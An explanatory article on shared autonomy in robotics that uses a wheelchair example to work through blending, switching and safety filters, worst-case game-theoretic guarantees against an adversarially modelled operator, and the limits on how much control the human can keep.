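# Worst-case guarantees in shared autonomy: reaching a goal whatever the human operator does

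## What shared autonomy is and why some analyses treat the human as an opponent

In shared autonomy, a person's commands and an automatic controller's commands together determine what one robot does. It lies between manual teleoperation, where a person steers every movement, and full autonomy, where the person at most chooses a destination. Examples include wheelchairs that help their users steer around furniture, surgical robots that damp a surgeon's tremor, and cars that add torque to the driver's steering. Many engineers call it shared control.

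*Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the older term, "shared control", to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, and "shared autonomy" to ROTEX, a German space-robotics experiment of the early 1990s. In space, signal delays made direct steering impractical and automatic control was too unreliable to work alone, so engineers combined the two. The field is now large. The reviewers searched two journals and one conference for the years 2020–2024, found 405 papers and kept 195. The most common inputs were joysticks, keyboards and similar devices (54 papers), and the most common application was assistive robots (49). Evidence from users is more limited, as 41 of the papers had fewer than two participants and the median among the larger studies was ten.

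Most of these researchers measure things like workload, tracking error, success rate or completion time. A few want a stricter result, a proof that the robot reaches its goal whatever the person does with the controls, so they model the person as an opponent. This work is a small part of the field. The review sorts its papers into 21 modelling approaches, and game theory is not one of them.

### A wheelchair with two drivers

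A powered wheelchair can have both a joystick and an onboard planner, a program that computes a route from a map and sensor readings. If the user is in a corridor, the planner's goal might be a doorway at the far end. In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a chair by fitting a commercial powered wheelchair with a laser scanner, a stereo camera, a motion sensor and wheel encoders. When 21 adults without impairments drove it along a narrow corridor, there were significantly fewer collisions under shared control.

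Control engineers describe such a machine with four terms. The *state*, x, is everything about the chair that matters for what happens next, which here means its position, heading and speed. The *input*, u, is the command sent to the motors, here a forward speed and a turning rate. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the input, written x′ = f(x, u). For example, if the chair rolls straight ahead at 0.6 metres per second, the dynamics put it six centimetres further on after a tenth of a second. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an input to each state. The planner has a policy, since it always computes a command from the chair's state. The user presumably has something like one too, but nobody can write it down.

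At each moment the system then has two candidate inputs, the human's command h from the joystick and the robot's command r from the planner, but the motors can execute only one.

### Blending, switching and filtering

*Blending* executes a weighted mixture:

u = αh + (1 − α)r

The weight α is the user's share of control, from 0, where the planner drives alone, to 1, where the user does. Suppose the user commands 0.8 metres per second straight ahead while the planner commands 0.4 metres per second with a left turn of 30 degrees per second. With α = 0.5, the chair moves at 0.6 metres per second and turns left at 15 degrees per second. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the same formula for cars, where the weight can stay fixed or vary with the driver's condition.

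Averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If the user steers left of a pillar and the planner steers right of it, the average points at the pillar. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes how linear blending of the operator's and robot's inputs can cause such collisions even when nothing in the scene moves. Some commands also have no average. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* that "up" and "right" do not combine into a third command on a grid, so they blend the probabilities of choosing each command instead.

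*Switching* gives the whole command to one party at a time:

u = h or u = r

Switching is blending with α restricted to 1 and 0, as Cubuktepe and colleagues note. The main design question is who switches control and when. In the telepresence-robot experiment of *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), users in the switching condition chose between fully manual and fully autonomous driving. Other designs automate the choice. Under a rule described by Wang and colleagues, the human has control in safe situations, the automatic controller takes over in dangerous ones, and a preset mixture of the two applies in between. Switching also lets the operator look away for a while, whereas blending, according to *Flip-Team* (2026), needs the operator's input at every time step.

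A *filter* passes the human's command through unless it would break a stated requirement, and then changes it. The usual version makes the smallest change that will do:

u = the member of P(x) closest to h

P(x) is the set of inputs that keep the requirement attainable from state x. If the user's command h is already in P(x), the robot executes it unchanged. Computing P(x) is the hard part, because a command that does no immediate harm can make a later failure unavoidable. For example, a wheelchair heading for a wall at full speed may already be too close to stop. For this reason, the method in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) computes in advance a set of states from which some available input always keeps the robot within its constraints. A filter then changes the user's command just enough to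 keep the next state in that set.

A blunter kind of filter, the "least restrictive" filter in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023), follows the operator's command until the system reaches the boundary of danger, then replaces it entirely with the safe controller's command. Lidard and colleagues (2025) object in *Safety with Agency* that such last-moment overrides feel abrupt and weaken a driver's sense of control, so they prefer small, early corrections.

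Real machines mix these methods. The CoNav Chair, for example, blends the path implied by the joystick with the planner's path, then computes motor commands that follow the blended path while staying in free space.

### Guessing the goal

The planner needs a goal, which the user often has not stated. Much assistance therefore begins with *goal inference*, in which the system uses the user's recent inputs, and sometimes gaze, to estimate which of several destinations the user has in mind. This estimate can take a while to settle. In an experiment reported in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), a blending method gave no assistance at first because its prediction of the user's goal was still too uncertain.

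The estimate can also be wrong. A proof that the chair reaches the doorway takes the doorway as given, so if the user was heading for the lift next to it, the proof still holds but the chair takes the user to the wrong place.

### Authority and assurance

*Human authority* is how much the human's commands determine what the robot does. *Assurance* is a guarantee, under stated assumptions, that the robot meets a requirement such as reaching a goal or avoiding a collision. Designers want both. Cubuktepe and colleagues note that people usually prefer to keep as much control as possible and may disapprove of a robot that strays far from their commands. Users in the *Hindsight Optimization* experiments reported feeling less in control as autonomy increased.

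How much a guarantee limits the user's authority depends on what it requires. A guarantee against collisions blocks only commands that would lead to one, and wheelchair users rarely want to collide with anything. A guarantee that the chair will reach a doorway under every possible joystick input is more restrictive, because the user then cannot use the joystick to keep the chair away. If the user pulls back on the stick because there is smoke behind the door, that is just another input the controller must overcome in the proof. An emergency stop would help, but the guarantee does not cover it unless the designer includes it in the model, and then the robot is no longer guaranteed to arrive, because the person can stop it.

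So the same mathematical statement describes a chair that copes with its user's mistakes if the goal was right, and one that overrides its user's judgement if the goal was wrong.

### What the game consists of

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains, the other loses. The wheelchair task becomes such a game if a run scores 1 when the chair gets through the doorway and 0 when it does not. The robot's controller picks commands to raise the score, and the modelled human picks joystick inputs to lower it. The analysis assumes that this *adversarial human* always chooses the inputs that are worst for the robot's requirement, within given limits such as the range of the joystick.

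If the robot wins this game, the designer has a worst-case guarantee that the robot can respond to every human input in a way that still leads to the goal. The designer does not need to estimate how likely any input is, because a controller that succeeds against the worst sequence of inputs also succeeds when the inputs are careless, random or helpful, provided they stay within the same limits.

Whether a worst-case guarantee holds can depend on who moves first. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) describe a game in which the machine commits to an action each round and the human then makes the worst reply. The controller of a wheelchair that reads the joystick before driving the motors has an easier problem to solve, because it can respond to the input it has just received. A guarantee that assumes this order may fail if the joystick reading arrives late.

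Most game theory in shared control assumes less conflict than this. Wang and colleagues list non-cooperative games, in which driver and automation each pursue their own objective, and cooperative games, in which they optimise a common one. Neither kind requires the driver's objective to be the exact opposite of the car's. *Flip-Team* applies mathematical tools from research on hostile takeovers of control to a human and a machine with aligned aims.

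### Why assume the worst of the operator

The adversarial model sets a bound on the operator's behaviour without assuming a motive, so applying it to a wheelchair doesn't imply that the user is trying to crash. Bridge engineers similarly design for a maximum load without predicting the traffic on a given day. Bajcsy and Fisac call the opponent in their game a "virtual" adversary.

People produce bad inputs for many reasons. A hand may slip off the stick, or a startled user may grip it and push harder in the wrong direction. Some users have a tremor, and others steer through sensors that read muscle or brain activity. Hagenow and colleagues report that in such low-fidelity settings, the raw human input is typically not enough to complete the task. According to Wang and colleagues, drivers who only supervise an automated car become bored and distracted, and need a long time to take back control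 in a critical situation.

An attentive operator can still misread the scene. Cubuktepe and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair crossing a room where a robotic vacuum cleaner is moving. The user does not fully perceive how the vacuum cleaner moves, so a route that looks sensible ends in a crash. The operator may also misjudge the machine. Chaubey and colleagues point out that users often have limited knowledge of a robot's joint limits, actuators and internal dynamics. A remotely operated robot may receive commands that do not come from the operator, because an attacker can manipulate the wireless link, as Sabouri (2026) describes in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*.

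These causes have little in common, but they all act through the same joystick. Reliable models of operators are scarce, so a designer would struggle to model each cause and estimate how often it occurs. *Safe and Stable Teleoperation of Quadrotor UAVs under Haptic Shared Autonomy* (2024) lists the user's intentions among the things that mathematical models cannot capture in practice. Wang and colleagues make the narrower criticism that the most popular steering models assume the driver's desired path is known exactly.

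Bajcsy and Fisac add that a method covering all plausible behaviour, likely or not, also includes people whose behaviour is rare in the data. This seems an advantage for wheelchairs, because a statistical model fitted to the 21 unimpaired adults who tested the CoNav Chair might describe its intended users poorly.

Oh and colleagues warn that guarding against worst-case human decisions can make robots overly conservative, and Bajcsy and Fisac accept that this happens even in ordinary interactions. Bajcsy and Fisac propose adjusting the limits on the modelled human's actions, from everything physically possible down to what a reasonable person might do. Another group of researchers models the human as fallible rather than hostile and proves results on that basis.

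Assuming narrower bounds on the opponent's actions enlarges the region in which the system may act freely, but if the bounds are too narrow, the guarantee may not apply to the real machine. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) describe this tradeoff in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, where the game is between a controller and a physical disturbance. They demonstrated the problem with a small quadrotor near the ground. When they switched on a fan that the model did not account for, the aircraft could hit the ground even under a policy designed to be robust, unless it also checked its model against its measurements. A wheelchair's guarantee would fail in the same way if a joystick fault fell outside the assumed range.

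### Steering the robot or standing next to it

Papers on "human-robot safety" often mix two settings. In the first, the human's input moves the robot itself, as with the wheelchair. In the second, the human is a separate body nearby, such as a pedestrian in front of an automated car or a co-worker beside a robot arm. *Hindsight Optimization* calls the first teleoperation and the second teaming. Most of the worst-case literature addresses the second setting. Oh and colleagues wrote in 2025 that filters for robots interacting with other humans were well developed, while similar formulations for shared control remained scarce.

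Results for a robot facing a pedestrian do not automatically carry over to the wheelchair. That robot fully controls its own motors, and its designer cannot restrict how the pedestrian moves. In the wheelchair, the planner and the user, who is treated as the opponent, send commands to the same motors, and the designer decides how much of the user's input gets through. If the planner can reach the doorway alone, arrival is easy to guarantee by setting α = 0 and ignoring the joystick, but the result is no longer shared autonomy. The useful results leave the user some authority, and for blending it is sometimes possible to calculate the largest human share at which the robot is still guaranteed to reach the goal.

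## Proofs about mixed commands and the largest share the human can have

Many robots blend their operator's commands with their own or switch between the two, but Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) argue in *Flip Co-op* that the usual rules lack theoretical guarantees. School algebra is enough to prove a worst-case guarantee for a blend with a fixed human share, at least on a floor without obstacles. The same algebra gives the largest share the human can have before the guarantee fails.

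### Ten metres of open floor

Imagine a chair that can move in any direction without turning first. Its goal is a patch of floor whose edge is 10 metres away, with nothing in between. The human's command h and the robot's command r are both velocities of at most 1 metre per second, and the motors execute the blend

u = αh + (1 − α)r

Suppose the robot always commands full speed straight at the goal. Its part of the blend closes the distance at 1 − α metres per second. The human can take at most α off that, by pushing straight away from the goal. A sideways push does less harm, because it leaves the closing speed at that moment unchanged and the robot re-aims as the chair drifts. The distance therefore shrinks by at least 1 − 2α metres per second whatever the human does, and the chair arrives within

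T = 10/(1 − 2α) seconds

No other way of driving gives the robot a better guarantee, because a human who always pushes straight away from the goal keeps the closing speed at or below 1 − 2α. Game theorists call this pair of policies a *saddle point*, meaning that neither side can improve its worst case by changing its own policy.

| Human share α | Human helps | Human lets go | Human pushes away |
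|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| 0.1 | 10 s | 11.1 s | 12.5 s |
| 0.3 | 10 s | 14.3 s | 25 s |
| 0.45 | 10 s | 18.2 s | 100 s |
| 0.5 | 10 s | 20 s | never |

As the human's share α grows, the guaranteed time rises slowly at first and then steeply. Going from 0.3 to 0.45 quadruples it. At 0.5 the human can hold the chair still, and above that can drive it backwards. If the user lets go of the stick, a chair with α = 0.5 still arrives in 20 seconds, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that it usually fails to arrive.

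A deadline lowers the limit. If the chair must arrive within T seconds, the human's share can be at most ½(1 − 10/T), which is 0.25 for a 20-second deadline and 0.375 for 40 seconds. The limit of one half holds only because both commands have the same maximum speed. If the designer scales the joystick so that the human can command at most 0.5 metres per second, the robot can guarantee reaching the goal with any human share below two thirds. This larger share gives the human less influence than it suggests, because a share of 0.6 on the scaled joystick moves the chair at no more than 0.3 metres per second.

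By the same calculation, a user with α above one half can reach their goal whatever the robot does, at a closing speed of 2α − 1. If the planner has chosen the doorway but the user wants the lift, 10 metres away, then with α = 0.7 the user can get there in at most 25 seconds. So with equal speed limits, whichever of the two has more than half the control is guaranteed to be able to reach its goal, even if the robot has the wrong goal or the user is making a mistake. No fixed share gives both this guarantee, and a share of exactly one half gives it to neither. The designer has to judge separately which kind of error is worse.

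### Adding momentum

Real chairs have mass, so a more realistic model treats the commands as accelerations. Let each be at most 1 metre per second squared, and let the chair start at rest and finish at rest at a point 10 metres away. The robot can count on a net acceleration of 1 − 2α in whichever direction it needs. It speeds up over the first 5 metres and slows down over the last 5, so the guaranteed time is

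T = 2√(10/(1 − 2α)) seconds

That is 6.3 seconds when the robot drives alone, 10 seconds at α = 0.3 and 20 seconds at α = 0.45. The delay grows more slowly because of the square root, but the limit on the human's share is still one half.

In this version, the worst human pushes away from the goal until halfway, which slows the chair's acceleration, and then pushes towards it, which makes the chair harder to stop. A human who pushed away throughout would help with the braking, and a robot that could rely on this would arrive in about 8.4 seconds at α = 0.3.

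The guaranteed time depends on whether the chair must stop at the goal. Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators*, analyse systems in which the inputs set a velocity, an acceleration or some higher derivative of position, and they require the system to reach its target position without fixing its final speed. Without a stopping requirement, the guaranteed time at α = 0.3 falls to 7.1 seconds because the chair never brakes. It would then cross the goal at 2.8 metres per second, too fast for someone who wants to get into a lift.

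Because of momentum, the robot must also start braking farther from a wall when it shares control with a human. From 1 metre per second, a robot driving alone can stop in half a metre. At α = 0.3, with the human pushing towards the wall, it needs 1.25 metres. The blended chair may therefore be unable to avoid a crash from a position that is safe for the robot alone.

### Cancelling the joystick

A robot that reads the joystick before driving the motors can get the same guarantee in a more drastic way. It picks the velocity z that it wants the chair to have, and commands

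r = (z − αh)/(1 − α)

Putting this into the blend gives u = z, so the human's command drops out. The robot's command stays within its limit as long as z is no faster than 1 − 2α. At α = 0.3, the chair moves towards the goal at 0.4 metres per second. The robot commands the full 1 metre per second towards the goal if the user pushes away from it, and 0.14 metres per second if the user pushes towards it. The chair arrives after 25 seconds whatever the user does with the joystick.

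This user has a share of 0.3 but no authority. A robot that always commands full speed toward the goal gives the same 25-second guarantee as one that cancels the user's input, but leaves the user some influence. A user who helps arrives in 10 seconds, and one who keeps pushing at right angles to the goal takes a curved route and arrives in 14.3 seconds.

Cancellation also works for more complicated machines. In *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2022), Bouvier and Ornik use a theorem by Hájek to turn the game into a problem without an opponent. The leftover pushes are those the controller could still deliver after cancelling any hostile input. The controller can bring the system to a chosen resting state at time T against every hostile input if and only if the leftover pushes could do so with no opponent. In the wheelchair example, the robot's pushes fill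 a disc of radius 1 − α and the human's fill a disc of radius α. The leftover pushes therefore fill a disc of radius 1 − 2α, which determines both arrival times.

Bouvier and Ornik had broken machinery in mind, such as the thrusters on the Nauka module, which misfired after it docked with the International Space Station and left the station without control of its orientation for 45 minutes. But the mathematics requires only that the unwanted input has known limits and that the controller can measure it immediately, so it also applies to a person's joystick commands. In *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (2021), Bouvier, Xu and Ornik score such systems by dividing the shortest time to reach the goal when every input helps by the shortest time when the unwanted input is as harmful as possible. A score near 1 means that the unwanted input adds little time. For the blended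 chair, the score is 1 − 2α, where α is the human's share, so a share of 0.3 gives a score of 0.4.

Hájek's theorem applies to linear systems, in which the rate of change of the state is a weighted sum of the state and the inputs. A real wheelchair isn't linear, because its direction of travel depends on its heading. *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Sharpless, Chow and Herbert, 2024) handles nonlinear systems by bounding the error of a linear model and treating that error as another opponent. A controller that reaches the goal despite the worst error within the bound will also reach it despite the actual error. Allowing for the worst error reduces the margin, however. If the model of the chair could be wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the guaranteed closing speed would fall to 0.9 − 2α. The largest share the human could have would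 then be just under 0.45, and arrival at α = 0.3 would take up to 33 seconds instead of 25.

Cancellation also depends on reading the joystick quickly. *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (2023) applies the idea of leftover pushes to a vehicle that has lost control of a thruster and whose controller reacts late. Suppose the chair's robot cancels what the joystick was doing half a second ago, at α = 0.3. When the commands are velocities, the errors largely offset one another, and the chair stays within 15 centimetres of its intended position. When they are accelerations, a steady push during the first half second leaves an error of 0.15 metres per second in the chair's speed. This puts the chair about 1.5 metres off after 10 seconds, unless the robot also uses the chair's measured position to correct the error.

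### When the share is the wrong measure

A single number for the human's share makes sense only if the human and the robot can push in the same directions. With ordinary cruise control, for example, the robot controls the car's speed and the human controls the steering. If the goal is 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left, a human who does nothing hostile and just holds the wheel straight will keep the car from ever reaching it, however fast the robot can drive.

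Hájek's construction gives the same answer. Suppose the human can push the machine sideways and the robot can only push it forwards or backwards. None of the robot's pushes can cancel a sideways one, so the set of leftover pushes is empty. For machines whose inputs set velocities directly, Bouvier and colleagues prove that a controller can reach every target only if it can more than match the hostile inputs in every direction. The guarantee for the chair therefore already fails at α = 0.5, where the human and the robot are equally strong.

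It also follows that some kinds of human control don't delay the chair at all. For example, the user can have complete control of the seat's tilt, a share of 1. A designer might also give the user a large share of the speed and a small share of the steering. The calculation then has to treat each direction separately, because an average would hide the share that matters for the guarantee.

The machine's own motion can also break a guarantee. Bouvier and Ornik show that even when the controller has some push left over in every direction, it can bring a linear system to rest from every starting state only if the system doesn't run away by itself. A two-wheeled balancing robot does run away, because it falls faster the further it leans. Once it leans too far, its limited motors can't bring it upright, even with α = 0. A larger human share makes the recoverable range smaller. For such a machine,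 the designer needs to know both the largest share the human can have and which starting states the guarantee covers.

### The general game

Finding those states is the main problem in the theory of *differential games*, which are games played in continuous time on a moving system. Rufus Isaacs began the theory in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, where he studied military pursuit. His best-known example is the "homicidal chauffeur", in which the driver of a fast but clumsy car tries to run over a slower, more agile pedestrian. As in the cruise-control example, the outcome depends on turning as well as speed. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) also describes an early NASA study that used the theory to compare a manually piloted vehicle with an optimally controlled one. The study concluded that solutions to such games could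 give a pilot useful information, but that engineers did not yet accept them as a means of automatic control.

For the wheelchair, the game needs a score that reflects both arrival and collisions. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, build one from two functions of the state. The first, l, is the distance to the edge of the goal, counted as negative inside it. The second, g, is positive when the chair is in forbidden space and negative when it is clear. The score of a run is

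min over τ of max{ l at time τ, the largest g up to time τ }

For each moment τ, the expression in braces is zero or less only if the chair is in the goal at τ and has hit nothing on the way. The minimum is the value at the best moment of the run. Suppose the chair passes a pillar with 30 centimetres to spare and stops 10 centimetres inside the goal. Its score is −0.1, and the robot wins. If the chair had gone 5 centimetres into the space the designer had ruled out around the pillar, its score could not have dropped below 0.05, even if it had then parked in the middle of the goal. Collisions after arrival don't count. Fisac and colleagues give a stricter score that includes them, but they don't analyse it.

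The value function V(x, t) is the score when the chair is in state x at time t and both players play optimally until a deadline T. The winning set consists of the states where V is zero or less. From any of these states, the robot can reach the goal by T without a collision, whatever permitted input the human gives.

To compute V, one works backwards from the deadline, when there is no time left to move and V is simply the larger of l and g. At earlier times V satisfies a version of the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*:

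max{ min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l − V }, g − V } = 0

where H = min over r of max over h of ∇V · f(x, r, h)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes under the two commands, and the gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest. Their dot product, ∇V · f, is the rate at which the chair's motion changes the value V. The robot chooses r to minimize this rate, the human chooses h to maximize it, and H is the resulting rate. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes because less time is left. Where ∂V/∂t + H = 0, V stays constant when both choose optimally.

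Of the other terms, l − V ensures that, on permitted ground, the value is never worse than the current distance from the goal, because the robot can count the present moment as its closest approach. The term g − V ensures that the value is never better than the current trespass, because later driving can't undo a collision.

The chair on the open floor makes a good check. With α below one half, try

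V = l − (1 − 2α)(T − t)

V rises over time at a rate of 1 − 2α. The gradient has length 1 and points away from the goal, so the robot's best command contributes −(1 − α) to H and the human's best contributes +α. H is therefore −(1 − 2α), and adding it to the rate of change of V gives zero, as required. The winning set is everything within (1 − 2α)(T − t) metres of the goal. With 25 seconds left and α = 0.3, it extends 10 metres from the goal, which matches the earlier calculation. When α is one half or more, the solution is V = l and the winning set is only the goal.

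Most value functions are not smooth everywhere. For example, V can have a crease, and therefore no gradient, where passing the pillar on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right. Mathematicians handle this with *viscosity solutions*, which are generalised solutions that allow creases but are still unique. *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (2009) includes a proof that its value function is the unique viscosity solution. Fisac and colleagues extend the method to goals and obstacles that move on a known schedule. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation*, drop the deadline and find the states from which one player can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

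The equation is hard to solve because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. According to *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (2025), the practical limit is six or seven variables.

### Who moves first and what each player sees

A guarantee also depends on what information the robot has when it chooses its command. Suppose the robot commits in advance to driving straight ahead at full speed, without measuring its position along the way. At α = 0.3, a human who pushes steadily to one side bends the path so much that the chair never gets closer than 3.9 metres to the centre of the goal. With the same α, the robot reaches the goal if it can measure its position and re-aim as it drives.

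Seeing the joystick as well might help the robot further. In the theory, the player with this advantage uses a *nonanticipative strategy*, a rule for responding to the opponent's actions up to the present moment but not to future ones. The solution is the *upper value* of the game if the human has the advantage and the *lower value* if the robot does. The robot wants a low score, so the lower value is at least as good for it, and its winning set is at least as large.

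The two values coincide under *Isaacs' condition*, which requires that

min over r of max over h of ∇V · f = max over h of min over r of ∇V · f

for every state and every possible gradient. On the left the robot commits first and the human replies. On the right they go in the opposite order. A fixed blend on the open floor satisfies the condition, because

∇V · f = α∇V · h + (1 − α)∇V · r

Each player's choice affects only its own term, so neither gains by waiting to see what the other does. The robot can therefore keep its 25-second guarantee without reading the joystick, as long as it can measure its position and respond continuously. The same holds for a wheelchair with a forward speed and a turning rate, since its motion is also a sum of the two players' contributions. This result can fail if the designer makes α depend on how much the two commands disagree, because each player's choice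 then affects both terms.

Whether the robot can guarantee reaching the goal can depend on who chooses first, even when the machine and its limits stay the same. Suppose the human has a gear lever with forward and reverse positions, and the robot has a throttle that can push either way. The chair's velocity is the throttle setting multiplied by +1 or −1, depending on the gear. If the robot sees the gear first, it picks the matching throttle direction and covers the 10 metres in 10 seconds. If the human can shift gear after seeing the throttle, they can make every push send the chair the wrong way, so the robot's best choice is to stand still.

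Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, argue that Isaacs' condition generally fails in their problems, which involve robot arms with complicated dynamics and penalties that rise sharply near a collision. They therefore have the robot plan for the upper value. In their version, the robot commits to a whole sequence of actions, and the human replies with the worst possible sequence. This is a cautious assumption, since a real robot can revise its plan as it goes, and a real person doesn't know the plan in advance.

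### Charging the human for effort

So far the human has had a hard limit and could push at that limit for free. Another approach removes the limit and makes the human pay for pushing. Let x be the chair's position along a line, measured from the goal, and let the two commands simply add, so that the chair's velocity is r + h. The cost, added up over time, is

x² + r² − γ²h²

The robot acts to make this total small, and the human acts to make it large. The chair's distance from the goal and the robot's effort both add to the total. The human's effort reduces it, so a hostile human pushes only when the push adds more to the total than the effort takes away. The designer uses γ to set how much the human's effort reduces the total.

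This game has an exact solution. Guess that the value function is kx² for some number k. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for this cost is then

min over r of max over h of { x² + r² − γ²h² + 2kx(r + h) } = 0

The robot's best choice is r = −kx, and the human's is h = kx/γ². Substituting both leaves x²(1 − k² + k²/γ²) = 0, and so

k = 1/√(1 − 1/γ²)

The robot steers back towards the goal with a command k times its distance from it. When γ is large, the human's pushing is heavily penalised and k is close to 1, the gain for a robot with no opponent. The gain rises to 1.15 at γ = 2 and 1.67 at γ = 1.25. At γ = 1 or below there is no solution, because the penalty on pushing is too small to stop the human from increasing the cost function without limit.

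The resulting guarantee differs from the earlier ones. For any human input, the total of x² + r² over the run is at most γ² times the total of h², plus kx² at the starting position. A human who makes little effort can therefore cause little trouble, but the chair may never reach the goal. If the human pushes steadily at 1 metre per second with γ = 1.25, the chair comes to rest 0.6 metres from the goal, where the two commands cancel. A higher gain shrinks this gap but never closes it. The model also puts no limit on the robot's speed, and at 10 metres from the goal this robot would command 16.7 metres per second.

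If both commands had a hard limit of 1 metre per second, the same chair would have no guarantee of progress, because the human could match anything the robot did. The effort penalty gives a weaker but useful guarantee here. It also leaves the user a little authority, since someone who has noticed smoke can hold the chair back a short distance for as long as they keep pushing.

Engineers like this version because the same method works for linear systems with many state variables. Christie and Losey use it to get an initial plan, then improve it with a random search that accounts for the real dynamics. They also let the designer narrow the range of human actions that the robot prepares for. Their robot is a drone sharing a room with a person, so the human in their game doesn't steer it.

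### Getting past a pillar

With obstacles, averaging two safe commands can again produce an unsafe one. Suppose a pillar stands 5 metres in front of the chair, and the chair's centre must stay at least 0.6 metres from the pillar's centre. The user steers for a point 1 metre to the left of the pillar's centre and the planner steers for a point 1 metre to the right, both at the same speed. Either command alone is safe. The blend aims at a point 1 − 2α metres to the right of the pillar's centre, so the chair hits the pillar if α is between about 0.2 and 0.8, and heads straight for its centre at α = 0.5.

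The underlying reason is that the safe directions aren't *convex*, so a mixture of two safe directions can fall in the gap between them. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* traces the problem to the assumption that the operator and the robot each have only one possible future. Its author, Trautman, proposes choosing the most probable combination of what the operator, the robot and the surroundings will do. The robot might then join the user on the left, even if it rated the right slightly higher. Trautman proves that this is optimal relative to a probability model, so the proofs don't cover a user who does something very unlikely under that model.

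Trautman thinks that simply blocking unsafe commands can also go wrong. In one of his thought experiments, a crowd is waiting for a lift, and the operator of a robot hears that the lift is about to arrive. The operator steers straight ahead, correctly expecting the way to clear. The robot has no information about the lift, so its collision safeguard, working as designed, ignores the command and sends the robot to the edge of the corridor, where it gets stuck beside the crowd.

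A worst-case guarantee is still possible with the pillar there. The collision happens because the planner computes its command without accounting for the joystick. At α = 0.3, a planner that does account for it can still give the chair any velocity up to 0.4 metres per second. If the path around the pillar is 12 metres long, the chair can follow it in 30 seconds whatever the user does. For a chair that can move in any direction and stop instantly, the human's share can still be anything below one half.

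A *harmonic potential* does this without reading the joystick. Imagine that the floor is a metal plate, with the goal held at temperature 0 and the walls and obstacles held at temperature 1. Once the heat has settled, the temperature φ at each point is the average of the temperatures around it. That means there can be no cold spot except the goal, so a robot that always heads in the direction of steepest cooling can't get trapped in a dead end. If the robot commands full speed in that direction and α is below one half, the temperature at the chair's position falls at a rate of at least

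(1 − 2α)|∇φ|

where |∇φ| is the steepness of the temperature at that point. The temperature only ever goes down, so the chair can't reach an obstacle, where it would be 1. If the steepness is at least m everywhere along the way, the chair reaches the goal within φ₀/(m(1 − 2α)) seconds, where φ₀ is the temperature at the start. For example, with φ₀ = 0.8, m = 0.05 per metre and α = 0.3, the limit is 40 seconds. The robot can also keep the chair at the goal once it is there. Control theorists call this *finite-time stability*, to distinguish it from an approach that gets ever closer without arriving.

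The proof assumes a complete map, stationary obstacles, accurate position measurements and a chair that responds immediately in any direction. The steepness condition is also hard to meet, because each free-standing obstacle creates a point, typically on the side facing away from the goal, where the routes to its left and right balance and the steepness drops to zero. A hostile human could steer the chair towards such a point, where the time limit no longer applies, so the designer needs an extra rule there, such as choosing one side and keeping to it. The robot also pushes at full strength the whole time, even when the user is already steering safely round the other side of the pillar.

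## Proofs about filters that let the human steer until the goal is at risk

A filter can guarantee the same arrival time as a blend and leave the user alone until arrival is at risk. The simplest design is the least restrictive filter, which works in three steps:

1. Before the journey, the designer computes the winning set for a robot that drives alone, using the value function V.
2. While the chair is inside this set (V below zero), the motors execute the user's command unchanged.
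3. When the chair reaches the boundary of the set (V equal to zero), the robot's best command replaces the user's.

Because V changes continuously along the chair's path, the chair can't leave the winning set without first reaching its boundary. At the boundary, the robot's best command keeps V from rising above zero, so the goal stays reachable.

This filter ignores the user's command at the boundary, so the robot's only opponent in the game is the environment, such as a sloping floor or slipping wheels. The guarantee therefore holds for any user. In a blend, the user's command always affects the motion, so the computation of V has to include the worst thing the user could do. Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls the filter design "minimally invasive" and points out that the controller inside the set can be a human operator.

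### Safe but stuck

A *safety filter* keeps the robot out of forbidden states, such as collisions, while a *liveness filter* makes sure it reaches its goal. Safety alone doesn't guarantee arrival, because a robot can stay safe by standing still forever.

Jiang, Di Franco and Astolfi, in *Shared-Control for the Kinematic and the Dynamic Models of a Mobile Robot*, designed a safety filter with wheelchairs in mind. The robot measures the distance to the obstacle ahead and takes over if the user's commanded speed is too high for that distance. It hands control back only when the command is well below the takeover limit. This gap, called *hysteresis*, stops control from switching rapidly back and forth. The paper proves that the robot never leaves the permitted area and that it executes the user's command unchanged in the safe region. In one experiment, an operator drove a real robot freely around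 a room, and it stopped in front of a wall while the operator was still pushing the joystick forwards. The filter worked as intended, but it would not help a user reach a doorway on the other side of the room.

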